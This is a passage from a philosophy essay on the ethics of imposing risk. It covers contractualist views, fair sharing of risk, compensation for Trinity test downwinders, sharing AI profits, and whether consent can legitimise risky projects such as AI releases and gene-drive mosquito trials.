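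Ex post contractualists seem to have to prefer the paralysing vaccine, which leaves all one million children without the use of a leg, to the unreliable one. With the unreliable vaccine about 1,000 children will die, and it is practically certain that at least one will. That child would have a stronger complaint than any child with a paralysed leg, because death is worse.

Ex ante contractualists prefer the unreliable vaccine. Rüger explains why with some illustrative numbers. Let a life in full health be worth 10 to a child, a life with one paralysed leg 8, and death 0. Each child's expected value is then:

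paralysing vaccine: 8

unreliable vaccine: 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 0 = 9.99

Anyone choosing for one child, and caring only about that child, would pick the unreliable vaccine. Frick argues that choosing for a million children is making this choice a million times, so the answer should be the same. If a child died after receiving the unreliable vaccine, the decision-maker could still truthfully tell the parents that the choice had been in their child's best interest given what anyone knew. That would be false for the 1,000 children whom the selective vaccine was certain to fail, so ex ante contractualists prefer even the paralysing vaccine to the selective one. Someone who counted only expected deaths would see no difference between the selective and unreliable vaccines.

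Suikkanen (2019) sets out another of Frick's arguments in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*. In it, a girl called Clara is the only patient. She takes the unreliable vaccine and is unlucky, but she has no complaint because the gamble was sensible. An unlucky child in the group of a million could have a stronger complaint than Clara only because some other child would have died instead. But contractualists are supposed to count only what happens to the person complaining.

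Aaron James, who also defends the ex ante view, and others object that judging by outcomes threatens to rule out many useful activities, including aviation and bridge building. Over enough flights some people will die, and a death is worse than the burden on anyone else of having to take the train. That is a powerful reason to start from prospects, since no modern society could live by judging outcomes instead.

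Looking only at prospects could also justify abuse. Scanlon considered a rule under which doctors pick a tiny minority at random and force them to undergo painful and dangerous experiments. Everyone's prospects might improve, since each person is far more likely to benefit from the discoveries than to become a subject. Frick replies that contractualists should break a policy into stages and ask whether each act is justifiable to everyone at the time. Experimenting on an unwilling patient fails this test. By the same reasoning, even if starting a long project was in everyone's interest, the people running it need to justify each later step anew, and any warning signs that have appeared since count against continuing.

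### Does it matter who the victim is?

Rüger thinks the ex ante view goes wrong when someone is certain to die but nobody knows who. In one example, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, 25 of heavy glass and one of ordinary glass. You must decide whether he shoots at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose glass will stop the bullets but whose debris will leave each person inside with a minor permanent disfigurement. If you refuse to choose, he kills everyone. If you can see that a hostage called Zeta is in the ordinary box, every contractualist would save her.

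Now suppose the boxes are opaque, and neither you nor the hostages know who is where. Rüger values life with the disfigurement at 9.5 out of 10, so each hostage's expected value is:

he shoots at the 25 heavy boxes: (1/26) × 10 + (25/26) × 9.5 = 9.52

he shoots at the ordinary box: (1/26) × 0 + (25/26) × 10 = 9.62

Ex ante contractualists must therefore let the villain kill the person in the ordinary box. Rüger cannot see why opaque glass should make any difference, and he objects that someone dies to spare others a minor harm, which is what contractualism was supposed to prevent. The number of hostages also matters again, since with 20 instead of 26 the same arithmetic would favour saving the person in the ordinary box. A defender can answer that all 26 hostages, thinking only of themselves, would ask for the ordinary box to be shot, but this holds only until one of them finds out which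 box that is.

Governments face a less gruesome version of this question. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines two chemicals, with 1,000 people exposed to each. One gives five people an otherwise very rare liver cancer, so doctors can identify the victims. The other raises the number of leukaemia cases from 10 to 15, and nobody can tell which five patients the chemical made ill. Societies spend far more per life to save people they can identify, such as trapped miners, than to prevent deaths among people they cannot. Hansson finds this difference hard to defend because the suffering seems to be the same.

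Frick defends ex ante contractualism up to a point. A miner called Gareth will almost certainly die unless his employer pays for a rescue, but the same money would cut the risk of a fatal accident for 100 colleagues from 3% to 1%, saving two lives on average. Gareth's complaint is near-certain death and each colleague's is a two-point increase in risk, so on this view Gareth comes first. The comparison stays the same with a million colleagues, even though the safety work would then save 20,000 lives. Frick rejects that result, saying that other moral considerations, such as the sheer loss of life, can then outweigh what we owe to Gareth. Rüger replies that ex post contractualists could defend their own view in the same way, and that contractualism is worth little if its defenders can turn to other principles whenever it gives the wrong answer.

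As a compromise, Suikkanen judges by outcomes but counts having lived under a risk as a complaint in addition to any actual harm. In Mass Vaccination, a child with a paralysed leg can complain about the paralysis and about having faced a 100% risk of it. A child who died after the unreliable vaccine can complain about dying and about having faced a 0.1% risk of death. If risk counts heavily enough, the paralysed child has the stronger complaint overall, so the unreliable vaccine is preferable after all.

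How heavily would it have to count? On Rüger's scale the paralysed leg costs a child 2 and death costs 10. Suppose the complaint about risk is the expected loss multiplied by some weight *w*:

paralysing vaccine: 2 + 2*w*

unreliable vaccine: 10 + 0.01*w*

The paralysed child's complaint is larger only if *w* is more than about 4. Four-fifths of the complaint would then be about having been certain to lose the use of the leg, and only a fifth about losing it, which is hard to believe. Suikkanen does not commit to a weight. He shows that for any plausible opinion about such cases, some weighting will produce it, so his compromise gives little guidance to someone who doesn't already have an opinion.

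Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, doubts that contractualists have a workable middle way. If people choose principles before knowing how things will turn out, each will want the ones that give them the best prospects, and when risks fall evenly these are roughly the ones that produce the best total. If they choose after knowing, someone can veto almost anything. Many contractualists try to avoid both results by counting harms that are certain in full and discounting uncertain ones. Fried answers that whether a harm is certain depends on how one describes the act. A vaccine that kills one patient in a million is a tiny risk to each patient, but it will kill about ten people if ten million take it. She concludes that contractualists are either adding up harms under another name or forbidding nearly everything.

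Fried's charge is not quite right about Frick. In the case of the million miners, his theory clearly gives a different verdict from adding up harms and benefits, although he doesn't accept that verdict. Fried also grants an exception when some people know in advance that they face much greater risks than others. She thinks giving those people a veto is a real alternative to adding up, and a desirable one. Contractualism therefore has much more to offer when a risk falls unevenly than when everyone faces the same risk, as they would with human extinction.

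### Separate risks and a shared risk

Compare two ways of endangering a million people. In one, each person faces an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of dying. In the other, there is a single 1-in-1,000 chance that all of them die together. The expected deaths are equal:

1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000

With separate risks, the number of deaths will almost certainly be between 900 and 1,100. With the shared risk, there is a 99.9% chance that nobody dies and a 0.1% chance that everybody does.

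Imagine another vaccine for the million children. There is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the whole batch is faulty, in which case every child dies. Otherwise it works perfectly. Someone who goes by expected deaths will treat this vaccine and the unreliable one as equally bad. So will someone who believes in a right with a threshold, because each child's risk is 0.1% either way. Hansson's test gives the same answer for both if the benefits to each person are the same. Ex ante contractualists also have to treat them alike. Each child's expected value is 9.99 with either vaccine, so Frick's argument gives no reason to prefer one.

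One version of ex post contractualism has a stranger result, in which a benefit much too small to justify the separate risks could justify gambling with everyone at once. Scanlon originally said that complaints should not be discounted for the chance that nobody will suffer the harm, which would rule out both gambles and nearly everything else. Steuwer describes the more workable version that gives the strange result. It discounts the complaint of whoever turns out worst off by the chance that they escape harm. With separate risks, someone is practically certain to die, so that person's complaint keeps its full strength, but with the shared risk there is only a 1-in-1,000 chance that anyone dies, so the complaint shrinks to a thousandth.

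Steuwer, who rejects the ex post view, illustrates this with an example involving 40 million Californians. Officials can avert a disaster by sacrificing one man's leg, or they can endanger California. If the danger is a roulette wheel that is certain to kill exactly one Californian, ex post contractualists will sacrifice the leg. If it is a gas with a one-in-40-million chance of killing every Californian, they will release the gas, although the expected number of deaths is again one. They could avoid this result by adding up the 40 million small complaints, but then they would struggle to explain why the football fans may not add up theirs against Jones.

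The ex ante view has its own problem when a risk is shared by all of humanity. The strongest complaint against a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is one person's one-in-a-million chance of dying, and it is no stronger with eight billion people at risk than with eight. Suppose releasing a new AI model carries this risk, but one known patient will die unless a company releases it at once. That patient's complaint against waiting is stronger than anyone's complaint against the release, so ex ante contractualists would have to favour the release, even though the risk amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. As in the case of the million miners, the total number of expected deaths seems a better guide.

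Contractualists could reply that people lose more in an extinction than their own lives. A mother who accepts a 1-in-1,000 risk for herself might refuse the same risk if her children would die with her, and a scientist might care whether anyone is left to use her work. Contractualists can count these complaints because they are personal, and they make a shared risk worse for each person than an equal risk that each faces separately, though no one knows how much worse. The reply also leaves out people who would never be born, whose claims raise separate difficulties.

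Steuwer's own solution discounts a complaint for real chance in the world but not for ignorance. If someone's genes already determine that a chemical will kill them, their complaint has full strength, even if nobody can identify them. This is appealing in the glass boxes case, but it would have helped little before the first atomic test. The laws of physics already determined whether the atmosphere would ignite, and the physicists' doubts were about their own calculations. If only real chance counts, humanity's complaint against the test was either overwhelming or non-existent, and nobody could be sure beforehand which.

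### Being in someone else's power

So far a complaint has depended on how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. In December 2018, some residents of Chandler, Arizona, were slashing the tyres of self-driving cars, throwing rocks at them and waving guns. One car had nearly hit the O'Polkas' ten-year-old son. "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test," his mother said. Maheshwari and Nyholm report that companies had moved tests of these cars to Arizona to avoid stricter safety rules in states like California, and that no rule required them to consult residents. None of the protesters was physically harmed, but Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that the companies still wronged them by deciding at will how safe their streets would be.

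They call this domination, being subject to someone else's power to interfere at will, whether or not that power is used. The classic example is an enslaved person whose kind master lets him do whatever he likes. He is still not free, because the master could change his mind at any time. Maheshwari and Nyholm would therefore add to Hansson's test the condition that a risk is acceptable only if the system or interaction that creates it does not involve domination.

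One objection is that this condemns far too much. Someone throwing a frisbee in a park also puts strangers at a slight risk without asking them. Maheshwari and Nyholm answer that in such cases domination is only one reason against the act, and the benefits often outweigh it. But elsewhere in the article they say that a dominating risk is likely to be impermissible whatever its benefits. The first claim is weaker and more defensible, since a ban that ignored benefits would bring back something close to the paralysis problem.

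Maheshwari and Nyholm's view differs most from the others when the decision-maker is benevolent. Suppose the head of an AI company has the best available estimate of the risk from a release, which is tiny, has good grounds to expect that the release will make every person on Earth better off, and would stop at the first sign of trouble. Nobody else can stop the release. It passes Hansson's original test, and an ex ante contractualist would find that no one has a strong enough complaint against it. Maheshwari and Nyholm would still object that eight billion people depend on one person's goodwill, and that the next head of the company may be less benevolent.

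That seems a sound objection to the arrangement, but it is less clearly an objection to the release. If the same person withheld the model, patients whom it might have cured would be just as much at that person's mercy. Giving an outside body the authority to overrule the decision, or the people at risk a real opportunity to contest it, would reduce that person's power. A benevolent company head who accepted the objection would have a reason to help set up such a check before releasing the model, even if the check was likely to approve the same decision.

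## Sharing out the risks and the benefits

An outside body with the power to stop a release might still approve one that endangers some people mainly for the benefit of others. A risk can be acceptable in total and still fall unfairly. Suppose a country of 10 million people is choosing between two designs for a factory. One would give off a gas that endangers only the 1,000 people in the nearest village, each of whom would have a 1% chance of dying from it. The other has a tall chimney that would spread the danger evenly over the whole country, so that each person's chance would be one in a million:

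village: 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 expected deaths

chimney: 10,000,000 × 0.000001 = 10 expected deaths

If the risks to different people are independent, about ten people will die with either design, so someone who only adds up deaths has no reason to prefer one. Someone who cares about equality has to say what should be equal. The chimney gives everyone the same risk of dying, whereas without it the villagers bear all the danger. But the outcomes are just as unequal with the chimney, because about ten people still die and everyone else still lives. Prioritarians think the same loss matters more when it falls on someone who is worse off, so they would favour the chimney if the villagers are poorer than most people in the country and keeping the gas in the village if they are richer.

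The chimney seems fairer if everything else is equal, but everything else rarely is. If the chimney raised the number of deaths from 10 to 12, a defender of equal prospects would have to explain why sharing the danger evenly justified two more deaths. It also matters who benefits. According to Steel's summary, the legal theorist Gregory Keating thinks fairness requires a "proportional alignment of burden and benefit" across people. If the thousand villagers own the factory and keep all the profits, the chimney would endanger ten million people for the villagers' gain.

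*Just Social Risk Imposition and the Demand for Fair Risk Sharing* (Cai, 2022) combines the two concerns. Many common risks are a by-product of how a society has chosen to arrange its institutions, so the society has to justify them to the people who bear them. Cai argues that victims must receive compensation and that everyone who benefits from the risk must share the cost, which is a case for social insurance. On this view, the country could perhaps build the factory without the chimney as long as everyone who uses its products helps to pay the victims, but not if a slightly different design offered similar benefits at a lower risk.

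### Downwind of the first atomic test

Minimising expected deaths favours putting dangerous projects where few people live. The Manhattan Project's leaders chose a site in the New Mexico desert for the Trinity test of July 1945 partly because it seemed isolated. But according to National Geographic's *U.S. lawmakers move urgently to recognize survivors of the first atomic bomb*, thousands of people lived within 40 miles of the site, some only 12 miles away.

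Nobody warned the people living downwind of the Trinity test. The National Park Service's *Trinity Test Downwinders* reports that officials issued a press release blaming the explosion, which people saw from up to 160 miles away, on an accident with ammunition and pyrotechnics. They considered an evacuation but decided against it because they feared causing panic or suspicion. Residents learned about the test only after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Many of them drank rainwater that ran off their roofs into cisterns and ate food they had grown, so they swallowed some of the fallout. Scientists bought some burned cattle to study the effects of radiation but collected no data on civilians because they thought this might alarm the public.

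The missing data make the harm hard to measure. In *Projected Cancer Risks to Residents of New Mexico from Exposure to Trinity*, Cahoon, Zhang and colleagues (2020) reconstructed the doses that the state's 581,489 residents probably received and applied risk figures mostly from Japanese survivors of the atomic bombs. They estimated that by 2034 the fallout will have caused 80 to 530 thyroid cancers, 210 to 460 other solid cancers and at most about ten leukaemias. The highest figures add up to about 1,000 cancers, the total given in *Up to 1,000 ‘downwinders’ likely got cancer from Trinity test, study says* (Wyland, 2020).

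Without the test, these residents would have had about 183,000 solid cancers, not counting thyroid and most skin cancers. The fallout increased that number by at most a quarter of one per cent across the state, but the harm was uneven. In the five counties with the heaviest fallout, Cahoon and colleagues attribute between 17% and 58% of thyroid cancers to the test. One- and two-year-olds there received about 15 times the average thyroid dose of children their age in the rest of the state.

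The estimates cover only cancer. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) reports that in October 1947 Kathryn Behnke, a health care provider in Roswell, wrote to the project's former radiation safety chief that about 35 infants had died there in August 1945. NTI's *Risky Business* quotes an official assurance that people's health was "not in any way endangered". Infant deaths in New Mexico seem to have risen in 1945, but published figures differ on how much, and nobody has established how many deaths the fallout caused. When the cancer estimates came out, the campaigner Tina Cordova complained in Medical Xpress' *Study* (2020) that "babies died and still no one is addressing that".

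Some of the fallout travelled much further, reaching 46 states within ten days. Philippe, Alzner and colleagues (2026) found this in *Reconstruction of fallout deposition from U.S. atmospheric nuclear tests* by combining historical weather data with a model of how particles move through the air. They did not estimate the effects on health, but the deposits were heaviest near the site. The test therefore combined both factory designs, with a presumably tiny risk for millions of people and a much larger one for families nearby. Those families gained no more from the bomb than other Americans did. Most of them were Native Americans or Hispanos, according to *The Fight for Recognition*, and many had to drive long distances to see a doctor. Giving priority to the worst off therefore also counts against distributing the risk this way.

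Compensation took almost 80 years to reach people downwind of the Trinity test. In 1990 Congress set up a scheme for uranium miners and people downwind of the later tests in Nevada, but left out those downwind of Trinity. By July 2025 the government had awarded more than $2.7 billion to 42,579 people, according to *Congress restores ‘Downwinder’ funds, expands eligibility*. The scheme lapsed in 2024, but Congress revived and widened it in a huge tax and spending bill that passed the Senate by 51 votes to 50 (Kimball, 2025, *Republican Spending Bill Revives Program for Radiation Victims*). The bill became law on 4 July 2025, twelve days before the 80th anniversary of the Trinity test.

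The U.S. Congress' *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* (2025) now offers $100,000 to people who spent at least a year in New Mexico between September 1944 and November 1962 and later developed one of the listed cancers. Relatives can claim for people who have died, and all claims are due by the end of 2027. Congress apologises in the act and calls the money "partial restitution" for burdens that people bore "for the Nation as a whole". This is very close to Cai's reasoning, because the taxpayers who supposedly benefited are now sharing the cost. But the families of babies who died in August 1945 still get nothing, because the act covers only cancers that appeared at least two years after exposure, or at least five years for most types.

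### Paying people for a risk

If compensation is a condition of imposing a risk, as Cai thinks, decision-makers have to arrange it before they go ahead. They could pay people in advance for being at risk or wait and pay those who come to harm. Endörfer compares these options with the case of Jeb, an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path and never flies. Jeb and ten million others each have a one-in-a-million chance of serious injury from falling aircraft parts, and Jeb is unlucky and loses an arm. Suppose that $500,000 would fully make up for this. The airlines could pay that sum to each injured person afterwards, or they could pay everyone under the flight paths the expected loss beforehand:

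0.000001 × $500,000 = $0.50

Both schemes cost about $5 million. But Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell Jeb, after the accident, that he has already received his 50 cents. Ex ante contractualists have trouble explaining why, because the two schemes are worth the same to him before the accident. Endörfer takes this as a reason to judge risks by their outcomes instead.

Ex ante contractualists could reply that everyone has a duty to help an injured neighbour, regardless of what the airlines owe. Endörfer answers with a dilemma. If this help is worth as much as $500,000, then people who judge by outcomes can permit flying too, and the ex ante view loses its main advantage, that it forbids less. If the help is only a lift to the hospital, Jeb is still much worse off than he needed to be.

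A better reply is that Jeb could spend the 50 cents on insurance, which at a fair price would buy him $500,000 of cover. If he spent the money on something else, his complaint would be weaker. This reply works only if he knows about the risk and someone will insure him. Nobody in New Mexico could have insured against the bomb, because the Manhattan Project's leaders were determined to keep it secret. Paying people in advance is therefore fair only if decision-makers also tell them what the payment is for.

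Paying only the people who come to harm is often impractical because nobody can tell who they are. Doctors can't distinguish a cancer that fallout caused from one that would have developed anyway. Congress therefore pays everyone who was in the state long enough and later had a listed cancer. The estimates by Cahoon and colleagues imply that Trinity did not cause most of these cancers, but demanding proof would have meant paying almost nobody. People who stayed healthy get nothing, though they may still be owed something if, as Cai (2023) holds in *Risk and justice*, being subjected to a risk sets back a person's interest in autonomy. They would probably have valued the truth about what had happened more than a few dollars.

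Compensation cannot make every risk permissible. Endörfer imagines people who aim a revolver with five of its six chambers loaded at a stranger's legs, pull the trigger and then pay for the damage in full. This is plainly wrong, however generous the payment. No payment can make up for a death, so he would allow a practice that is almost certain to kill someone only if it had a special justification. One example is that the practice prevents more deaths than it causes, as letting ambulances break traffic rules presumably does.

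Human extinction rules out paying afterwards, but decision-makers could still pay in advance. Suppose they valued each life at the $100,000 that Congress pays for a cancer. For a one-in-a-million risk to eight billion people, they would owe:

0.000001 × $100,000 × 8,000,000,000 = $800 million

That is ten cents each, and a large company could afford it. For the 2% risk that Aaronson said he might accept, the bill would be $2,000 each, or $16 trillion in total. The price per life is obviously too low, but raising it would only increase the bill. Paying someone ten cents, or ten dollars, does not seem to entitle anyone to gamble with that person's life and the lives of everyone they know. And if the catastrophe happens, the money is worthless to the people who received it. An AI company could still owe compensation for smaller harms, such as lost jobs, but offering to pay for the risk of extinction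 does not make it permissible.

### Sharing the gains from AI

Even if nobody can make up for a catastrophe, decision-makers could try to ensure that everyone at risk gains when things go well. Furendal (2024), in *Collective ownership of AI*, points out that most AI revenue goes to a few companies and their often wealthy founders and leaders. In 2023, companies released 108 AI models and universities released 28, largely because the best models had become so expensive to train. Google's Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $190 million to train that year, compared with about $900 in 2017 for the company's first transformer, the type of model that today's chatbots developed from.

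In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, a pledge by a company to give away a share of its future profits from AI. The money could pay for a basic income or other ways of spreading the gains. Making the pledge costs the company little while the profits are still hypothetical, and it might earn some goodwill.

Furendal expects the pledge to remain an empty promise, since it is voluntary and companies like OpenAI have already retreated from some of their early ideals. A binding contract would hold companies to the pledge once they signed, but they could still refuse to sign. The sums would also have to be enormous. If a company made $100 billion in profit in a year and gave away a tenth of it, each person on Earth would get $1.25. Giving everyone $1,000 a year would take $8 trillion. Because the pledge depends on profit, a company losing money would owe nothing, however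 much danger it was creating.

Common ownership would give people a claim to the benefits that did not depend on a company's generosity. The government could build AI models itself, as it built the atomic bomb, or nationalise the companies. A milder option is to make companies pay some of their profits, in the form of shares, into a citizens' fund that would pay dividends to everyone.

Furendal's first argument for sharing the gains is that companies trained the models on enormous amounts of text, pictures and other material that people had put online. People who sell their own data typically earn only $5 to $15 a month, so paying each contributor separately would disappoint nearly everyone. Furendal suggests instead treating the material as a commons that belongs to everybody. He compares this with Thomas Paine's argument, at the end of the 18th century, that landowners had taken what was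 once common property and should therefore fund a grant to everyone who turned 21. A farmer in Malawi who has never been online would have a claim too, because it would rest on a shared human inheritance and not on having written any of the text.

The obvious objection is that copying a website, unlike fencing off a field, leaves it there for everyone else to use. Furendal replies that the first companies took the data when they were unusually cheap and plentiful, and that the internet is now filling up with AI-generated text that may be bad for training. This shows that the early companies had an advantage, but not that they took anything away from anyone. AI models have also improved a great deal since he wrote, so the shortage of human text has mattered less than he expected. He concedes that even if the argument succeeds, it supports only a fair share of the money, which a tax could provide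 without any change of ownership.

Furendal finds the case for common ownership most compelling when the concern is corporate power. Companies that grow rich enough can lobby against the taxes and rules meant to restrain them, and handing out some of their profits does not prevent this. Critics say that public ownership would slow innovation. Furendal answers that private companies already depend on publicly funded research, that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could attract good engineers, and that voters should be able to decide how fast AI progresses.

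Common ownership has two other drawbacks as a way to make a risk fair. Citizens' funds are national, so an American fund would presumably pay Americans, leaving the farmer in Malawi with the same share of the risk and none of the dividends. Norway has a large oil fund and still drills for oil, and a government that gets part of its revenue from AI profits likewise has a reason to approve the next release.

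### People who never wanted the risk

Suppose someone solved these problems and every person on Earth received an equal share of the gains. This would answer the complaint that a few people are getting rich by endangering everyone else. It would also largely meet Hansson's condition that a practice must benefit each person it puts at risk. The downwinders would have had a weaker complaint if the test had brought them clean water and a hospital, though they would still have had good reason to object to the secrecy.

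Other people complain that they did not want the gamble at all. If your neighbour secretly bets your house on a horse and wins, half of the winnings may be a fair share, but you can still object that you would have refused the bet, even at excellent odds. Whether you would refuse a bet depends on what you value. A person who is content with life as it is has just as much to lose as an ambitious scientist, but less to gain from a transformed world.

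Because Jeb is Amish, free flights would be no use to him. He might decide that a yearly cheque was worth a one-in-a-million chance of losing an arm, or he might prefer a sky without planes. The airlines can't find out which he prefers by calculating what the cheque is worth.

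## Asking for consent, and what can stand in for it

The airlines could ask Jeb. If he agreed to the flights in return for a yearly cheque, he would have much less to complain about after losing his arm, because he would have chosen the risk himself. Consent can make permissible an act that would otherwise wrong someone. For example, an operation that would be assault if done against a patient's will is treatment when the patient agrees to it.

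Medicine has the most developed rules about consent. Doctors used to rely on patients' trust that "doctor knows best". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes how, during the 20th century, this gave way to an approach that put patients in charge of their own care. In medical research, the Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments, calls the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". Consent doesn't count if the person is incompetent to decide, doesn't understand what they are agreeing to, or has been coerced or manipulated. Doctors must also accept a competent patient's refusal, even if the reason is bad. *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice* (Asveld, 2006) points out that people have since proposed informed consent as a way to legitimise the risks of new technology.

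### A veto for everyone

Häggström finds it plausible at first glance that Altman would be wrong to risk his life without his informed consent. He then reports a dilemma from Hansson. If everyone at risk has a veto, nobody can carry out any project that affects a great many people. Without a veto, what they give is not informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

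Some arithmetic shows how quickly a veto becomes unworkable. Suppose a proposal is so attractive that only one person in 10,000 would refuse it. In a village of 1,000 people, the chance that everyone agrees is:

0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

Among eight billion people, about 800,000 would refuse, and any one of them could stop the project.

Outside medicine, a veto can also decide what happens to other people. A patient who turns down an operation usually doesn't affect other people's treatment, but someone who vetoes a malaria programme decides that the neighbours' children will go on catching malaria. If everyone had a veto over everything that affected them, any of eight billion people could block something the others need. This seems a better reason to reject a universal veto than its inconvenience.

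Hansson has two further objections. Engineers often can't tell exactly whom a project will affect, so they don't know whom to ask. A request for consent also presents people with a finished proposal, so villagers asked to accept or refuse a dam get no chance to say they would have preferred a well.

The philosopher Jukka Varelius accepts that a veto is sometimes appropriate in collective decisions. Where it is not, he would still give people power in proportion to what they have at stake. For example, a landowner with no use for a field should not be able to keep it from people who need it to survive. This would work well for the factory that endangers one village, since the villagers would get most of the say. It helps less with extinction, because everyone's life would be at stake and everyone would get roughly equal power, much as in an ordinary vote.

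Under the Oxford Principles, a set of proposed rules for governing geoengineering, researchers should ideally obtain the prior informed consent of the people their work affects. In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, Wong (2016) doubts that anyone could do this for a scheme like spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Some of the people affected are not yet born, scientists are too uncertain about the effects to inform anyone properly, and nobody can opt out of the climate. He thinks people who insist on explicit consent assume an ideal of democracy in which everyone takes part directly, and that someone who prefers government by representatives might accept something short of explicit consent.

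One approach he describes is to choose the kind of consent to suit the case, taking into account what the affected people believe and how hard it would be to ask them all. But the more people a project endangers, the harder it is to ask them all, so the most dangerous projects could go ahead with the weakest consent.

### What people would have agreed to

An unconscious patient arrives at a hospital bleeding badly, and the doctors operate because the patient would surely want them to. This is hypothetical consent, and it seems good enough here because the doctors can't ask or wait, and they know what nearly everyone in this position wants. If a nurse then finds a signed card in the patient's wallet refusing blood transfusions, the doctors can no longer claim that the patient would have agreed to one.

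Political philosophers usually mean something more abstract by hypothetical consent. They imagine fully rational people choosing under fair conditions, as Rawls did, and conclude that whatever those people would accept is legitimate. Wong repeats an objection associated with Ronald Dworkin, that real people have not agreed to anything. If the decision is acceptable because the imagined conditions are fair, one could appeal to fairness directly and leave consent out. That seems right. Like the contractualist question of what people could reasonably reject, this kind of hypothetical consent can help show that a decision is justified, but it gives nobody the right to make it. Wong adds that people with different religions and ideas of a good life may not accept the same imagined conditions, especially for a technology that could change what a human life is like.

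A decision-maker could make the simpler claim that people as they are now would say yes. The technology critic Tristan Harris, quoted in a Daily Maverick column, says that the heads of the top AI laboratories believe there is an 80% chance of utopia and a 20% chance that everyone dies, and are willing to take that bet. "Did they ask us?" he says. Harris may be exaggerating what they believe. But unlike the doctors, a company that thinks the public would accept its gamble can survey a large sample of people within weeks. If most say no, the claim is false. The company might reply that they would agree if they understood the technology better, but then it is endangering people based on what better-informed versions of them would say.

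### Consent by living here, and by buying

Locke thought that people tacitly consent to a government by living in its territory, or even by travelling on its roads. David Hume replied that one might as well say that a man carried onto a ship asleep consents to the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea. Hume's reply suggests testing tacit consent by asking what a person would have to do to refuse. Somebody who walks into a boxing ring wearing gloves has agreed to be punched, because they could easily have stayed out, but someone who would rather not live on a planet with nuclear weapons has no such option.

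Another version infers consent from the risks people already accept. If they accept the risks of driving, the argument goes, they have implicitly accepted any new technology that is no more dangerous. Wong objects that this requires a common scale for risks whose probabilities may be unknown. It also assumes that people apply the same values in every part of life and never change them. A motorcyclist may accept the danger of the road and still object to a much smaller danger from a chemical plant. And the experts who compare the risks end up deciding what everyone else has agreed to.

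A column on the conservative website Townhall applies the idea to AI. Amodei admitted in a television interview that no one had elected him, and the column argues that no one should have. It says voters are fearful and can't foresee what an invention will lead to, so a society that voted on every advance would probably stop advancing. Company leaders answer instead to the market, which rewards useful risks and punishes bad ones, and to a government that regulates the effects. The column claims that "AI is already being driven democratically" in that sense.

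Purchases do show something. Millions of people paying for a product is good evidence that they find it useful, and a customer who knows that a chatbot makes mistakes has arguably accepted the risk of getting a wrong answer. But it does not follow that customers have accepted a risk of catastrophe, even for themselves. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, and two billion customers contribute equally to keeping it running. A customer who cancels reduces the risk by at most:

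0.000001 ÷ 2,000,000,000 = 5 × 10⁻¹⁶

That is one in two million billion. So someone who thought the release was completely reckless could still sensibly subscribe, because cancelling would give up the benefits and leave the danger almost unchanged.

The users of an AI model cannot consent for the other six billion people, who don't use it and would die in the same catastrophe. Airline passengers accept the risk of flying when they buy a ticket, but they cannot accept for Jeb the risk that an engine part will fall on him. The market doesn't protect these people either, because customers punish a company for taking a bad risk only afterwards, by leaving.

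The column's author could appeal instead to government, since the public elects the politicians who decide what companies may sell. This argument is stronger, but it relies on votes rather than purchases, and the farmer in Malawi cannot vote in American elections. The column also says democracy belongs in deciding "who holds power and how far that power reaches". A company that can endanger everyone alive holds a good deal of power, so by this standard people should have a say over it.

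### Asking a village

Scientists who want to release modified mosquitoes have tried to get consent from whole communities. A gene drive is a genetic element that more offspring inherit than normal, so it spreads through a population over generations. A gene drive could reduce the number of mosquitoes that carry malaria. According to UA.News' *African countries seek control over gene drive decisions*, nobody has yet released gene-drive mosquitoes into the wild, and the research consortium Target Malaria hopes to start field trials by 2030. The consortium has practised with simpler insects.

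In July 2019 Target Malaria released about 6,400 genetically modified male mosquitoes in Bana, a village of some 130 family compounds in Burkina Faso. The males were sterile and carried no gene drive. Researchers wanted to learn how long they lived and how far they flew, and the villagers could expect no protection from malaria. *Small-scale release of non-gene drive mosquitoes in Burkina Faso* (Pare Toe, Barry and colleagues, 2021), written by people who worked on the project, describes how it got permission. Researchers held 35 long interviews and 15 group discussions to find out how the village made decisions, explained the plan with pictures and a play, and agreed with the villagers on who could speak for them. In 2018 the chief, a councillor and two members of the village development council signed a form on everyone's behalf. Households could refuse to let researchers collect mosquitoes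 in their homes, but no individual could refuse the release.

This division follows the usual guidance. Kolopack, Lavery and colleagues (2017), in *Informed consent in field trials of gene-drive mosquitoes*, argue that researchers need a person's own consent to take blood, carry out a survey or, in some cases, use the person's home. Living near a release site does not by itself make someone a research subject, especially since most trials release males, which do not bite, so the rules for medical research don't give each neighbour a veto. The neighbours may still have a claim, and Kolopack and colleagues treat fair authorisation as a separate and more important question.

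Four months before the release, the team surveyed the village. Of 148 people who answered, 143 agreed with the plan. Fewer could describe it. Pare Toe and colleagues give the figure as 56%, though the counts they print, 76 out of 126, come to 60%. A doctor would hesitate to operate on a patient who couldn't describe the operation. The team was also asking about its own project, and its interviewers looked first for the head of each household, so the survey is weaker evidence about everyone else, although the team found no significant difference between the views of majority and marginalised groups. The team released the mosquitoes even though five people had not said yes. Singh (2019), in *Informed consent and community engagement in open field research*, asks what researchers owe to such people. Researchers seem to owe them at least a hearing before the decision.

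Representatives can plausibly consent to a small local trial that will end by itself, if the people they speak for chose them and a refusal would have been final. Target Malaria had committed to doing nothing without the agreement of the people directly affected. This kind of consent fails if the villagers disown the signatures or if the effects reach people whom the signatories don't represent. The African Centre for Biodiversity (2025) alleges something like the first failure, saying that the project in Burkina Faso used intimidation and false promises and divided communities. But Barbosa, Pare Toe and colleagues (2021), in *Engagement and social acceptance in genome editing for human benefit*, report that the people of Bana confirmed their agreement to the national biosafety agency and to journalists. They concede that a project may seem to have a conflict of interest when it both informs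 people and asks for their permission.

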